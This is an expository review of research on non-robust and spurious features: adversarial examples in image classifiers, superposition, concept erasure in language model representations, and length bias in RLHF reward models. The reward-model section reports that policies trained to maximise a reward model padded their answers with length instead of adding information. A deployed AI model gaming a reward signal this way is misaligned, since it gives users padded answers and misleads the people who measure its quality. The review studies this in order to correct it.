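The journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper in August 2019, together with a reply. One concern was that the tiny changes might have added traces of robust features to the images. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels make it useless, but a small push towards each image's assigned label makes it slightly predictive again, and a model can learn from that. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested this by training a linear model on robust features alone. It reached 23.5% accuracy from the random-label set, so leakage explains at least part of the 63.3%. It reached only 6.8% from the next-class set, which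 is below chance, so leakage does not undermine the stricter result.

Goh's second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), pointed out that the definitions let a feature qualify as useful and non-robust merely because it adds a useless, fragile component to a useful, robust one. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues conceded this but replied that such features could not explain the next-class result, because the tiny change would flip only the useless component and the new model would associate the useful component with the wrong class.

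Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new model was just copying the old one through its labels. The reply was that copying helps only if the old model has learned something useful. If a model has learned to label green pictures as frogs, a second model trained on its labels will also associate green with frogs, and it will do better than chance because frogs often appear against green.

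Nakkiran (2019) made the most direct challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, building adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The method searches for a change that makes one model wrong while leaving ten others right, all with the same design but trained from different random starting points. With changes of length up to 2.5, ordinary attacks on one model also fooled a newly trained model 82.5% of the time, compared with only 1.7% for Nakkiran's attacks.

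Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of attack. A model trained on the ordinary attacks matched the true labels of unaltered images 33.2% of the time, compared with 2.8% for one trained on the new attacks. The second model had instead learned the shifted labels, which it matched 70.8% of the time. An attack's success is therefore not enough to show that it exploits a useful feature.

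The preference for invisible patterns also depended on the attack. When Nakkiran limited the change to each pixel value separately instead of the total length of the change, the model trained on ordinary attacks matched the true labels 23.7% of the time and the shifted labels 40.4%. It still learned real signal from the invisible patterns but relied more on the visible ones.

In a further example, a network became fragile even though the data contained no non-robust features. It was trained to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the training labels wrong. A simple rule for this task can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel value. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training examples, including wrong labels, changes of only 0.01 made it fail on almost all test images.

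Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such bugs exist. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples rely on useful features, so repairing bugs would not remove all vulnerability. That narrower claim still holds after the exchange, but the evidence does not fully support the paper's title.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the main experiment and obtained 62.0% from random labels and 33.4% from next-class labels. To tell the two kinds of attack apart, they also trained four more copies of the attacked model from different random starting points and measured how much the altered image changed those models' predictions. A large change suggests that the attack altered a feature in the data, while a small one suggests a bug in the attacked model.

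When each pixel value could change by at most 1/255, 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model were bugs by the loosest threshold used. At 8/255, almost none were. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes returned about 86% of the deliberately bug-like examples to their correct class, whereas 95% of ordinary attacks still fooled the model after the same changes.

The distinction matters when removing features because a developer can fix bugs without discarding signal. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours models whose error stays low when their weights change slightly. It greatly reduced the share of small attacks that were bug-like, but attackers did not need larger changes than before to alter the features the model used. With adversarial training, they needed changes about four times as large.

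### Do the patterns belong to the objects?

A pattern can predict the labels in a collection of photographs and still have little to do with the objects in them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed that a truly useful feature should help under several training methods. They compared supervised learning, which uses labels, with three methods that train without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, or removing added noise. After each kind of training, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to the resulting representation and compared its accuracy with the same method's accuracy on the original images.

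CIFAR-10 images carrying only robust features retained at least 79% of the original accuracy under every training method, while images carrying only non-robust features retained as little as 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection, non-robust features retained 65% of the original accuracy under supervised learning but only 14% under training by noise removal. Attacks transferred well between networks of different designs when they were trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

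Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method, much like a meaningless mark that an attacker plants in training images to trigger a chosen label. The comparison is not quite right, because non-robust patterns occur in ordinary test photographs and predict their labels, whereas a planted mark is absent from those photographs.

Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. A method without labels is unlikely to preserve a faint pattern when the visible content of the image is much stronger, and in the non-robust set that visible content does not match the label. The experiment therefore shows that these patterns are hard to learn without labels, which is a reason to doubt that they describe the objects well. They could still carry information about the target, because that depends on the data rather than the training method.

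In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that many non-robust features are small pieces of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. To test this, they trained classifiers on next-class labels, so that only non-robust features could help, and tested them on robustified images, where only robust features should help. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, the classifiers should have done no better than chance.

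On robustified CIFAR-10 images, the models scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, barely above the 10% expected by chance. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, they scored about 22% to 24%, against roughly 11% by chance. The ImageNet result is more convincing, though the test depends on the robustified images being free of unrelated non-robust features.

Robustified images may still contain non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues found that a model trained on such images resisted changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value only 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained model. Most successful attacks on it also affected the other copies of the model, so it had apparently learned non-robust features again. Like Springer and colleagues, they explain this by proposing that robust features are partly built from non-robust ones, so a model trained on the former can still learn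 the latter. If so, removing all the non-robust features from an image would also damage some of the robust ones.

### Features packed into shared directions

A feature's fragility may also depend on how a network stores it. Networks often represent more features than they have internal dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features then cannot all have directions at right angles to one another, so activating one slightly activates others. If a_i is the strength of feature i and v_i is its direction, with length 1, the network reads feature j as

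a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over all i other than j.

The second term is interference. It is usually small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an adversary can activate many together. Suppose feature j overlaps with 100 others, each with v_i · v_j = 0.2. Raising each of the others by 0.05 raises the reading of j by 1.0, although the combined change in feature strengths has a length of only 0.5. A change of the same length to feature j alone would raise its reading by 0.5.

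Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this account in small networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could only measure superposition indirectly, by how well a second network could break ResNet18's internal activity into separate features. The second network did this better for adversarially trained versions, as the account predicts. But they could not change superposition in ResNet18 directly, so they could not test whether it causes the vulnerability there.

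Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) give more specific evidence in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They calculated the most effective attack on small linear networks from the overlaps between class directions, and attacks found by a standard search nearly matched it. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The theory also explains why attacks transfer from one network to another. When correlations in the training data forced independently trained networks into the same arrangement of features, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the features were uncorrelated.

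For image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues compared the overlaps between classes with how real attacks affected classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 in CIFAR-10 models compressed to two dimensions before the final layer, but only 0.16 in those with ten. The two-dimensional models classified just 58.7% of unaltered images correctly, against 89.3% for the ten-dimensional ones. The account therefore works best for the less accurate models, although strong penalties on large weights produced similar overlaps without explicit compression. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

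Superposition can be consistent with the claim that non-robust features carry signal. Gorton and Lewis suggest that training on mislabelled images works because the attacks activate combinations of internal features that are useful on ordinary images. But their account changes what "non-robust" means. Under the original definition, a feature's fragility depends on the images and the allowed changes. If superposition causes the fragility, the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, and giving it more room in the network could be an alternative to removing it.

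Adversarial training may instead make a network discard the feature. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained small networks to reproduce 100 inputs, of which 30 were strong and 70 were weak. Over the range of settings reported, adversarial training discarded only the 70 weak inputs. In two of the four settings, ordinary training had kept all 100. Every input was part of the target, so discarding the weak ones removed real information. But the strong inputs were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so the 70 weak inputs together made up only about 0.3% of the squared size of the signal. The result is therefore weak evidence about networks in which the fragile features matter more.

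### Borders and backgrounds

Classifiers also use parts of unaltered photographs that people can see but would ignore. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, searched for small sets of pixels that alone kept a model confident in its answer. On CIFAR-10, models stayed confident with 95% of the image masked, though people could not recognise anything in what remained. On ImageNet, pixels near the border were enough for both training and testing.

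Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, because the model is highly confident of a class where people see no evidence for it. They stress that the patterns are statistically valid in these collections, since models trained on the selected pixels alone can do well on test images reduced in the same way. However, the search selects pixels using a model that processes the whole image, so the positions of the pixels it keeps may reveal something about the class. High accuracy on the reduced images therefore does not prove that the colours of those pixels carried all the information.

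When a filter removes everything except fine detail from ImageNet photographs, they look plain grey to people. Models trained and tested on these images still pick the correct class out of a thousand about half the time. Engstrom and colleagues took this as further evidence that models use predictive features that make no sense to people.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated the objects in ImageNet photographs from their backgrounds and recombined them. Models could classify images much better than chance from the background alone, so the background carries information about the object. But when the researchers chose the most misleading background for each object, models misclassified up to 87.5% of the images even though they had classified the object correctly on its own.

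That figure describes a deliberate worst case, not the error rate to expect when backgrounds vary naturally. Xiao and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to depend less on backgrounds. Models that make better use of the object may therefore be harmed less by the background, even when it is left in the image. A background may help in one place and mislead in another, like the grass behind the cows or signs of which hospital took an X-ray.

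### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy a model loses when it can no longer rely on non-robust features. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Study | Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 90.8% | 4.4 |
| Springer and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 86.5% | 7.6 |
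| Springer and colleagues, 2021 | ImageNet, nine classes | 94.8% | 82.9% | 11.9 |
| Crawford and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 87.8% | 6.3 |

In the 2026 comparison, adversarial training roughly doubled the error rate on ordinary images, from 5.9% to 12.2%. It also raised accuracy from 0.7% to 61.6% on images attacked with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. If both models face the same mixture of ordinary images and images attacked this way, the adversarially trained model makes fewer errors overall once attacked images exceed about 9% of the total.

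Ilyas and colleagues use a simple case to explain why adversarial training can reduce accuracy. Two classes have averages of +μ and −μ and vary in the same way around them. Ordinary training weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance. Adversarial training learns the same averages but treats every variance as larger. This shrinks the weights of measurements that vary little by the largest proportion.

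Suppose one measurement averages ±1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and a second averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second is the better predictor, but a change of 0.2 can reverse its average. Ordinary training gives it 40 times the weight of the first and achieves 98.7% accuracy, which falls to 9% under attacks of length 0.2. Adversarial training at a moderate setting reduces the ratio of weights to about 2, with accuracy of 88.6% on ordinary cases and 77% under attack. Dropping the second measurement would give 84.1% and 79%, so adversarial training keeps some of that measurement's signal but loses most of its benefit.

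In real networks, lost signal is probably not the only cause of the drop in accuracy. Adversarial training is a harder learning problem, and a network may need more data or capacity to solve it. Ilyas and colleagues also construct a case in which ordinary training produces a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists. In that case, removing the fragile feature doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

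Adversarial training is also a poor general remedy for features that stop working when conditions change. It protects models against small changes like those used in training, but it can make them more sensitive to broader ones. In one test, it lowered accuracy on photographs with added fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the small changes studied in this field are only a tiny part of the changes models should withstand.

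### Patterns as artefacts

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) proposes that an invisible pattern may be an artefact, produced by the interaction between the data and the system that processes them. Participants in the debate have mostly treated such patterns either as defects to remove or as real features that people happen not to see.

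Lens flare in a photograph is an example. The bright spots come from sunlight reflecting inside the lens, not from objects in the scene or a broken camera. A viewer can mistake them for objects, but someone who understands how they arise can use them to work out where the sun was. Buckner therefore thinks that simply discarding the patterns that networks find can lose useful information, and that trusting them naively is dangerous.

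The later experiments make it more plausible that processing helps to produce the patterns. Li and colleagues found that the usefulness of non-robust features depends heavily on the training method, and the superposition studies found that how a network packs its features helps determine which changes fool it. But the models trained on mislabelled images could classify new photographs, so the patterns also reflect something in the data.

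Before deciding whether to keep a pattern that has been called an artefact, a developer has to find out what produces it and whether the same process will operate where people use the model. For example, if a camera's image compression leaves slightly different traces on fur and on metal, those traces could help to separate cats from cars for as long as the cameras stay the same. A developer who knew this could keep the feature and check it whenever the cameras changed. They would not know when to stop trusting the feature if they knew only that it was invisible and predictive.

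## Language model experiments on erasing concepts and correcting for length

Some words matter mainly in combination with others, like "wasn't" in Eisenstein's toy reviews. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that researchers had been calling two different kinds of feature spurious. The first kind, such as punctuation at the end of a sentence, usually has no bearing on what the sentence claims. The second kind, such as the word "not", affects the claim, and even a careful human reader needs it, although it doesn't settle the label by itself.

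### Necessary and sufficient words

Joshi and colleagues worked with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. They borrowed two quantities from the study of causation. A feature's probability of necessity for a label is how often replacing the feature with something else that fits the sentence changes the label, among examples that have both. Its probability of sufficiency is how often adding the feature produces the label, among examples that have neither.

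If the first sentence is "The shop closed at noon", then "The shop did not close at noon" contradicts it, and replacing "not" with "indeed" removes the contradiction. Adding a negation to a sentence that doesn't contradict the first creates a contradiction in one of two examples. It does when "The shop closed at midday" becomes "The shop did not close at midday", but not when "The shop opened early" becomes "The shop did not open early", which still neither follows from the first sentence nor contradicts it. In these three examples, negation has a probability of necessity of 1 for contradiction and a probability of sufficiency of 1/2.

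Word overlap between the two sentences is a similar case. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Joshi and colleagues list four changes that reduce the overlap. Replacing "actor" with "teacher", "paid" with "liked", or "doctor" with "guard" removes the entailment, but replacing "the actor" with "an actor" does not. Three of the four changes alter the label, so the probability of necessity is 0.75.

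To estimate these probabilities on real data, they had a language model fill in replacements, and they themselves labelled 20 of the resulting examples. The probability of necessity was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. These estimates are rough because they come from only 20 examples, but the difference between punctuation and the other two is too large to be explained by sampling error.

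They then erased features from the representation of RoBERTa-large, a language model they had trained on data in which the feature and the label were independent. Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the feature, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. Erasing the feature for a pair of exclamation marks barely changed task accuracy. Word overlap became hard to predict only after about 300 rounds, and task accuracy then fell sharply on high-overlap pairs without entailment, the worst-affected group, and less on average. When they erased negation, accuracy stayed higher for longer and then dropped suddenly.

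This fits their explanation that erasing a necessary word also erases the combinations it belongs to, such as "not good". However, each round removes one of the representation's 1,024 directions, so some of the damage may come from how many directions the method removed, regardless of what they contained.

Balancing the training data preserved more accuracy than erasure did, but the model's accuracy still depended on overlap. A model trained only on high-overlap pairs, with all labels equally common, did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially when the correct label was entailment. Classifying the two groups takes different knowledge. "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week" because of what the words mean, while inferring that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place takes knowledge of the world. The same experiment with exclamation marks showed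 no such gap.

Tests for reliance on a necessary feature can also give misleading results. RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on high-overlap pairs without entailment from a specially written test set, but 93.6% on such pairs from the ordinary evaluation data. The special set uses constructions that are rare in the training data, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so a low score may reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap.

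Finding a feature in a representation is even weaker evidence. After balancing, a linear classifier could read word overlap from the representation about as easily as before, because the model still needed it in combination with other features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for a classifier that detects truthfulness from a language model's internal activity. Switching off features that both the classifier and the language model relied on changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered mainly to the classifier.

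### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that every correlation between a single word and a label in language understanding tasks is spurious. They reasoned that context can reverse the meaning of any word, and that how often this happens varies between collections of text.

Suppose 90% of reviews, good and bad alike, state their view directly ("was delicious", "was bland"), while 10% use a negation ("wasn't bland", "wasn't delicious"). If good and bad reviews are equally common, a review with a favourable adjective is good 90% of the time. In a collection where 40% of reviews use negation, that falls to 60%, so a model that relies on the adjective alone will do much worse there.

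Eisenstein accepts this danger but objects to treating all such correlations alike. Even in his toy reviews, every word is uninformative only if negated and plain wording are exactly balanced. A richer grammar adds more conditions, and natural text will almost never meet them all. Single-word correlations are therefore normal even in data that nobody would call biased.

Eisenstein also notes that how often people use a construction changes between settings much more readily than what its words mean. "Wasn't delicious" is a complaint whether negation is rare or common, so a model that learns the combination will work in both kinds of collection, but a model that has lost either word will not. The link between "pizza" and praise, however, could easily reverse among other reviewers.

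This doesn't give a developer grounds to single out negation. Changing "was" to "wasn't" reverses the verdict, and so does changing "delicious" to "disgusting". Neither the correlations nor the effects of changing the words support treating the two differently, even though people may feel that the adjective expresses the sentiment and the negation only modifies it. Eisenstein suggests that a reason to distinguish them might come from looking at several tasks together and preferring features that are each directly relevant to only a few labels.

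### When the concept and the task overlap

Erasing an irrelevant feature can hurt performance on a task if the feature and the task are correlated in the data used for the erasure. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) give the example of a classifier that is trained to detect grass but also partly detects cows' horns, in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*.

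Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, b for the bird in a photograph (positive for waterbirds) and g for the background (positive for water). Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation in training is 0.8. An erasure that prevents every linear model from predicting g can leave only combinations that are uncorrelated with it. Apart from rescaling, there is just one:

b − 0.8g.

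A classifier that uses this quantity treats water as evidence against a waterbird. If b and g are independent in later photographs and follow bell curves, the classifier is right about 57% of the time when bird and background match, and always right when they don't. Deleting only g would have left b intact, and every answer would have been right, but the erasure would have been incomplete.

Holstege and colleagues found the same reversal in a real network. Their Waterbirds images show landbirds and waterbirds on land or water, and the background matched the bird in 90% of the training images. The table gives accuracy on a test set without that correlation, averaged over the two kinds of bird. LEACE provably prevents every linear classifier from predicting the concept.

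| Method | Matching background | Other background |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 95.2% | 75.2% |
| LEACE | 69.8% | 93.3% |
| Joint subspaces | 90.3% | 89.6% |

The paper's own joint-subspace method fits two perpendicular directions at once, one to predict the concept and one to predict the task, then repeats this to find further directions. It removes a direction only if that direction predicts the concept better than guessing the most common value would, and better than it predicts the task.

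They also tested the methods on two other datasets. In CelebA, a set of photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair and the concept to remove was the person's sex. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the task was to detect contradictions and the concept to remove was a pair of exclamation marks. The next table shows accuracy in the worst-performing group, again after training with a 90% match. RLACE, another erasure method, searches for the projection that best hides the concept.

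| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| RLACE | 57.4% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Joint subspaces | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

The joint method was clearly best on photographs, but LEACE did better on the worst group in text. Holstege and colleagues suspect that training had mixed the concept and the task in the text representation, which would violate the assumption that the two lie at right angles. The joint method also needs labels for both the concept and the task. A developer with those labels could instead reweight the training examples, and the joint method is competitive with such techniques but not clearly better.

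Holstege and colleagues' MultiNLI results qualify those of Joshi and colleagues. Both groups used INLP to erase a pair of exclamation marks, which has no bearing on the label. When the marks and the label were independent, erasure left average accuracy unchanged in Holstege and colleagues' experiment too, at 84.6%. But when the marks matched the label 90% of the time, erasure cut average accuracy from 74.3% to 55.0%. Erasing a feature can therefore lower accuracy even if the feature is irrelevant to the sentence's meaning.

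A further test used a language model trained only on sentences without the exclamation marks, so training would not have taught it to use them. Erasing the marks should not have affected this model's accuracy, but every method except the joint one lowered it. The drop was larger when the correlation in the data used to fit the erasure was stronger.

Balancing those data first would avoid this damage, but it may also leave little for erasure to improve. When birds and backgrounds were independent in the training data, accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group was 87.3% without removal, and no removal method raised it above 87.6%.

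### A person's verdict on each feature

Concept erasure requires the developer to name the concept and label examples of it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method that requires neither. A person inspects the internal features behind a classifier's decisions and deletes those that seem irrelevant to the task.

Marks and colleagues tested it on short professional biographies. They trained a classifier to separate professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession predicted the label equally well. Nothing in the training data indicated which one the developer wanted. The classifier took its input from Pythia-70M, a small language model.

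To obtain features that a person could interpret, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. If x is the activity at one point in the model, then

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error,

where each v is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, and b is a constant. Training makes the error small while penalising large values of f, so most are zero on any one input. Here the list had 64 times as many features as x had dimensions. The error still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in x, and a person can't inspect whatever signal remains there.

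Next, they estimated how much the classifier's performance would change if each feature were set to zero, and kept the 67 features with the largest effects. For each one, they looked at the passages that activated it most strongly and the words it made the language model more or less likely to produce. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including features that promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. They set those features to zero and, in an optional last step, trained the classifier further on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses.

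The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table shows how often the classifier's answer matched each person's profession, and how often it matched the answer that gender alone would suggest.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
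| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Deleting most of the influential features improved the classifier greatly. Retraining then added 4.6 points, so some of the error after ablation came from disruption that retraining could repair. Using gender would still have helped the classifier fit the retraining data, but its predictions did not agree with gender more often after retraining. The final classifier matched one trained on balanced data, which suggests that the deletions removed little information about profession.

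The test can detect when too much information about profession has been deleted, but not when a deleted gender feature was a legitimate signal. Its designers included equal numbers of men and women in each profession, so gender doesn't help predict profession in the test. Suppose the classifier were used on equal numbers of nurses and professors, where 90% of the nurses and 50% of the professors are women. Guessing profession from gender alone would then be right 70% of the time. If a biography were too vague to reveal the profession, deleting gender would lose real information, though using gender might still be improper.

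Marks and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say an unintended signal is a problem because it is unintended, whether or not it predicts well. Removing such signals is a reasonable goal, and their results show that the method can achieve it. But the person is then judging what the classifier ought to use, and high accuracy on a test built around that judgment doesn't confirm that the person was right about what predicts well.

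A follow-up study supports this. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders by replacing the human judge with a language model that judged which features were related to each concept. They also ran the test without a judge, deleting the features that most affected the classifier or a second classifier trained to detect the unwanted signal. Each autoencoder's score was the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the deletions achieved.

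Scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81 across autoencoders. Autoencoders that did well on one tended to do well on the other, though the two scores could still differ. This suggests that having the judge assess each feature adds little to such a test once somebody has specified which signal is unwanted.

Karvonen and colleagues' results on Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model, clearly show the dependence on that choice. In this model, the classifier trained on male professors and female nurses relied mainly on profession, so they treated profession as the unwanted signal and deleted it to give the test something to correct. The table shows the best result for each model.

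| Model and deleted signal | Profession before | Profession after | Gender before | Gender after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, gender deleted | 72% | 91% | 77% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B, profession deleted | 86% | 65% | 64% | 83% |

Both rows count as successes because the score only measures whether the change went in the chosen direction. Half of the balanced test cases are male nurses and female professors, and for these any answer that is right about profession is wrong about gender. Most of the gain on one label is therefore a loss on the other.

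### Longer answers and better answers

Answer length is a harder case because developers can't say in advance how much of its effect is legitimate. A reward model learns from human preferences to score answers, and developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. Reward models often favour long answers. Length may partly track quality, since a longer answer can contain more information and some users ask for detail, but the extra length can also be padding.

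Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three sets of preferences in *A Long Way to Go*. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to general questions, and Stack uses votes on technical answers. RLCD contains artificial conversations in which a language model was instructed to write better and worse replies. In all three sets, the longer answer was preferred more often than not.

The next table shows how often each method picked the preferred answer, with the correlation between length and reward in brackets. For the balanced version, Singhal and colleagues dropped examples until preferred answers were as likely to be shorter by a given amount as longer by the same amount. For random pairing, they added examples that taught the reward model to prefer an answer to the question asked, even a rejected one, over an answer to a different question.

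| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Ordinary reward model | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| Random pairing added | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80% (0.43) |

Balancing lowered accuracy by seven to nine points. On WebGPT, it left the reward model less accurate than a rule that always chooses the longer answer. Part of the loss may come from having fewer training examples. Random pairing did not target length, but it reduced the correlation by between a third and a half without lowering accuracy. Teaching the model more about a core feature, whether the answer addresses the question, worked better here than removing the evidence about length.

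Reward models are used to train language models as well as to predict recorded preferences. A language model trained to maximise the reward can lengthen its answers without adding information, so training may weaken the link between length and quality. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length before and after such training, 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from writing longer answers.

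They then trained language models with a reward that depended only on how close each answer was to a target length. Automated judges compared these models' answers with the original model's. The length-only models won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Models trained with learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63% against the same original model.

The automated judges' possible bias towards longer answers may explain some of these results, but not all of them. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD than length-only training did, but those answers won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a penalty for departing from the original model discouraged repetition and led the trained model to write fuller descriptions. If so, length was a rough but partly useful guide to quality.

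On Stack, removing the length signal improved the language model's answers even though it made the reward model less accurate. The balanced reward model led to answers averaging 148 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 257 under the ordinary one, and the judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the balanced version won only 44% of the time. So a drop in accuracy on held-out preferences did not predict whether the language model would get better or worse.

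### How corrections can go too far

The simplest correction for length subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token. ODIN trains two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and uses only the quality output. Both methods treat the effect of length as linear. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fitted a curve instead and found that the reward rose steadily up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly.

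A linear penalty can overcorrect in that situation. Suppose each of the first 100 tokens adds 0.01 to the reward and later tokens add nothing. A penalty of 0.01 per token exactly cancels the effect for answers of up to 100 tokens, but subtracts one point too many from a 200-token answer.

Zhao and colleagues' method first trains an ordinary reward model, then trains a small network to predict its rewards from length alone. It then trains the reward model to match human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with those predictions, alternating updates between the two networks. The table shows how often the reward models agreed with human preferences, broken down by which answer people preferred.

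| Reward model | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

They interpret the loss in the first column as the removal of a shortcut, since a model that always chose the longer answer would score 100% there without understanding anything. But a gap between the first two columns doesn't prove that a model is using a shortcut. People preferred the longer answer in 58% of the pairs, so an unsure judge should lean slightly towards it.

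Suppose a judge who ignores length is right 70% of the time, both on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and on pairs where they preferred the shorter, and the judge's evidence follows a bell curve. If the judge then made the best use of the fact that people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs, accuracy would rise to about 80% on those pairs and fall to about 59% on the rest. Overall accuracy would rise to 71%. The ordinary Qwen model is close to this pattern, so it favoured longer answers roughly as much as people's preferences justified.

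The same calculation for a judge who is right 67% of the time gives 79% and 53%. The ordinary Gemma model scored only 47.6% where people preferred the shorter answer, which suggests that it did overvalue length. For predicting these preferences, removing the whole correlation was probably too strong a correction for Qwen and closer to right for Gemma. Overall accuracy changed by less than one point for both models, which is too little to confirm this.

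The language models trained with the corrected rewards improved. For Qwen, average answer length fell from 254 tokens to 174, and its length-adjusted win rate against the original model rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. Scores also rose on separate tests of conversation and instruction following, and Gemma improved on the same measures. These averages show no general harm from the correction, but answers to requests that need a long response could still have gotten worse.

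Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may truly depend on length, and that thorough explanations often deserve higher ratings than vague ones. They also describe another method, ALBM, that adjusts the reward according to the user's request. Such a correction could in principle penalise padding in a reply to a simple question and still reward detail when the user asks for it.

Correcting for length may also increase a reward model's reliance on other biases. In Khani and Liang's theory of linear models, removing one spurious feature shifted weight to another that explained the same training examples. Zhao and colleagues write that numbered lists, tables, particular sentence structures and favoured topics can also earn undeserved reward. If long answers in the preference data also contain more lists, a model that can no longer use length could use lists instead.

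The length experiments offer only indirect evidence about this. In RLCD, the correlation between length and reward was still 0.62 after balancing, so something in the replies still led the reward model to score longer ones higher. But when Singhal and colleagues penalised length during training on WebGPT and Stack, the language model's reward did not rise at all, which suggests that it had no other easy bias to exploit. Both papers evaluate their corrections mainly by length, reward and overall quality, so a rise in lists or tables could have gone unnoticed, especially if the judges liked them too.

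## Trials in new places and which surprising signals held up

For most of the experiments on images and text, researchers built test sets to separate one signal from another, so they had to know in advance which signal to doubt. Data from another hospital, region or year can reveal an unstable feature that nobody suspected.

Held-out data from the same source cannot show whether a surprising signal will hold up in a new place, because whatever linked the feature to the target in training is present there too. Suppose a clinic photographs suspicious moles next to a ruler and harmless ones without it. The ruler will predict cancer just as well in the clinic's held-out photographs. But a model that relies on the ruler will raise false alarms at a clinic that puts one beside every mole.

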